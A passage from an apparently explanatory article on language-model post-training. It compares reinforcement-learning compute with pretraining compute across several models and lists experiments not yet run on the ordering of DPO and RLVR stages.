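| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam, from Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
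| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 times |

The last ratio is an estimate, because Thinking Machines did not publish how many GPUs it used for pretraining. GPU-hours also overstate the computation in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating answers and uses the GPUs less fully.

Much of this computing no longer goes into maths problems. Lambert cites figures from a Microsoft training run in which a typical attempt at a maths or science problem took 7 minutes, while a typical attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Reinforcement learning at this scale can take more GPU time than all the training before it, so it is hard to describe as a finishing stage after preference tuning.

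### Comparisons still to be run

None of these studies makes the simplest comparison, which is to train one model with DPO and then RLVR, and another with RLVR and then DPO, using the same data and compute. Ettinger and colleagues removed the DPO stage rather than moving it, and their model had 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek did not report training V3-Base in Ai2's order.

This literature also has no comparison of human preference pairs with strong-and-weak-model pairs as preparation for large-scale RLVR. That comparison would show whether Ai2's result depends on preference tuning or only on the contrast between the responses in each pair. Specialist merging also needs a control in which one model is trained in a single sequence with the specialists' combined data and compute.

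Trying a second order at the scale of Beam would take about another 7 million GPU-hours. Many more groups could run the 7B version. Ai2 has released the data and the checkpoints, and Ettinger and colleagues repeated the 7B Think model's RLVR run in six days with Ai2's newer software.
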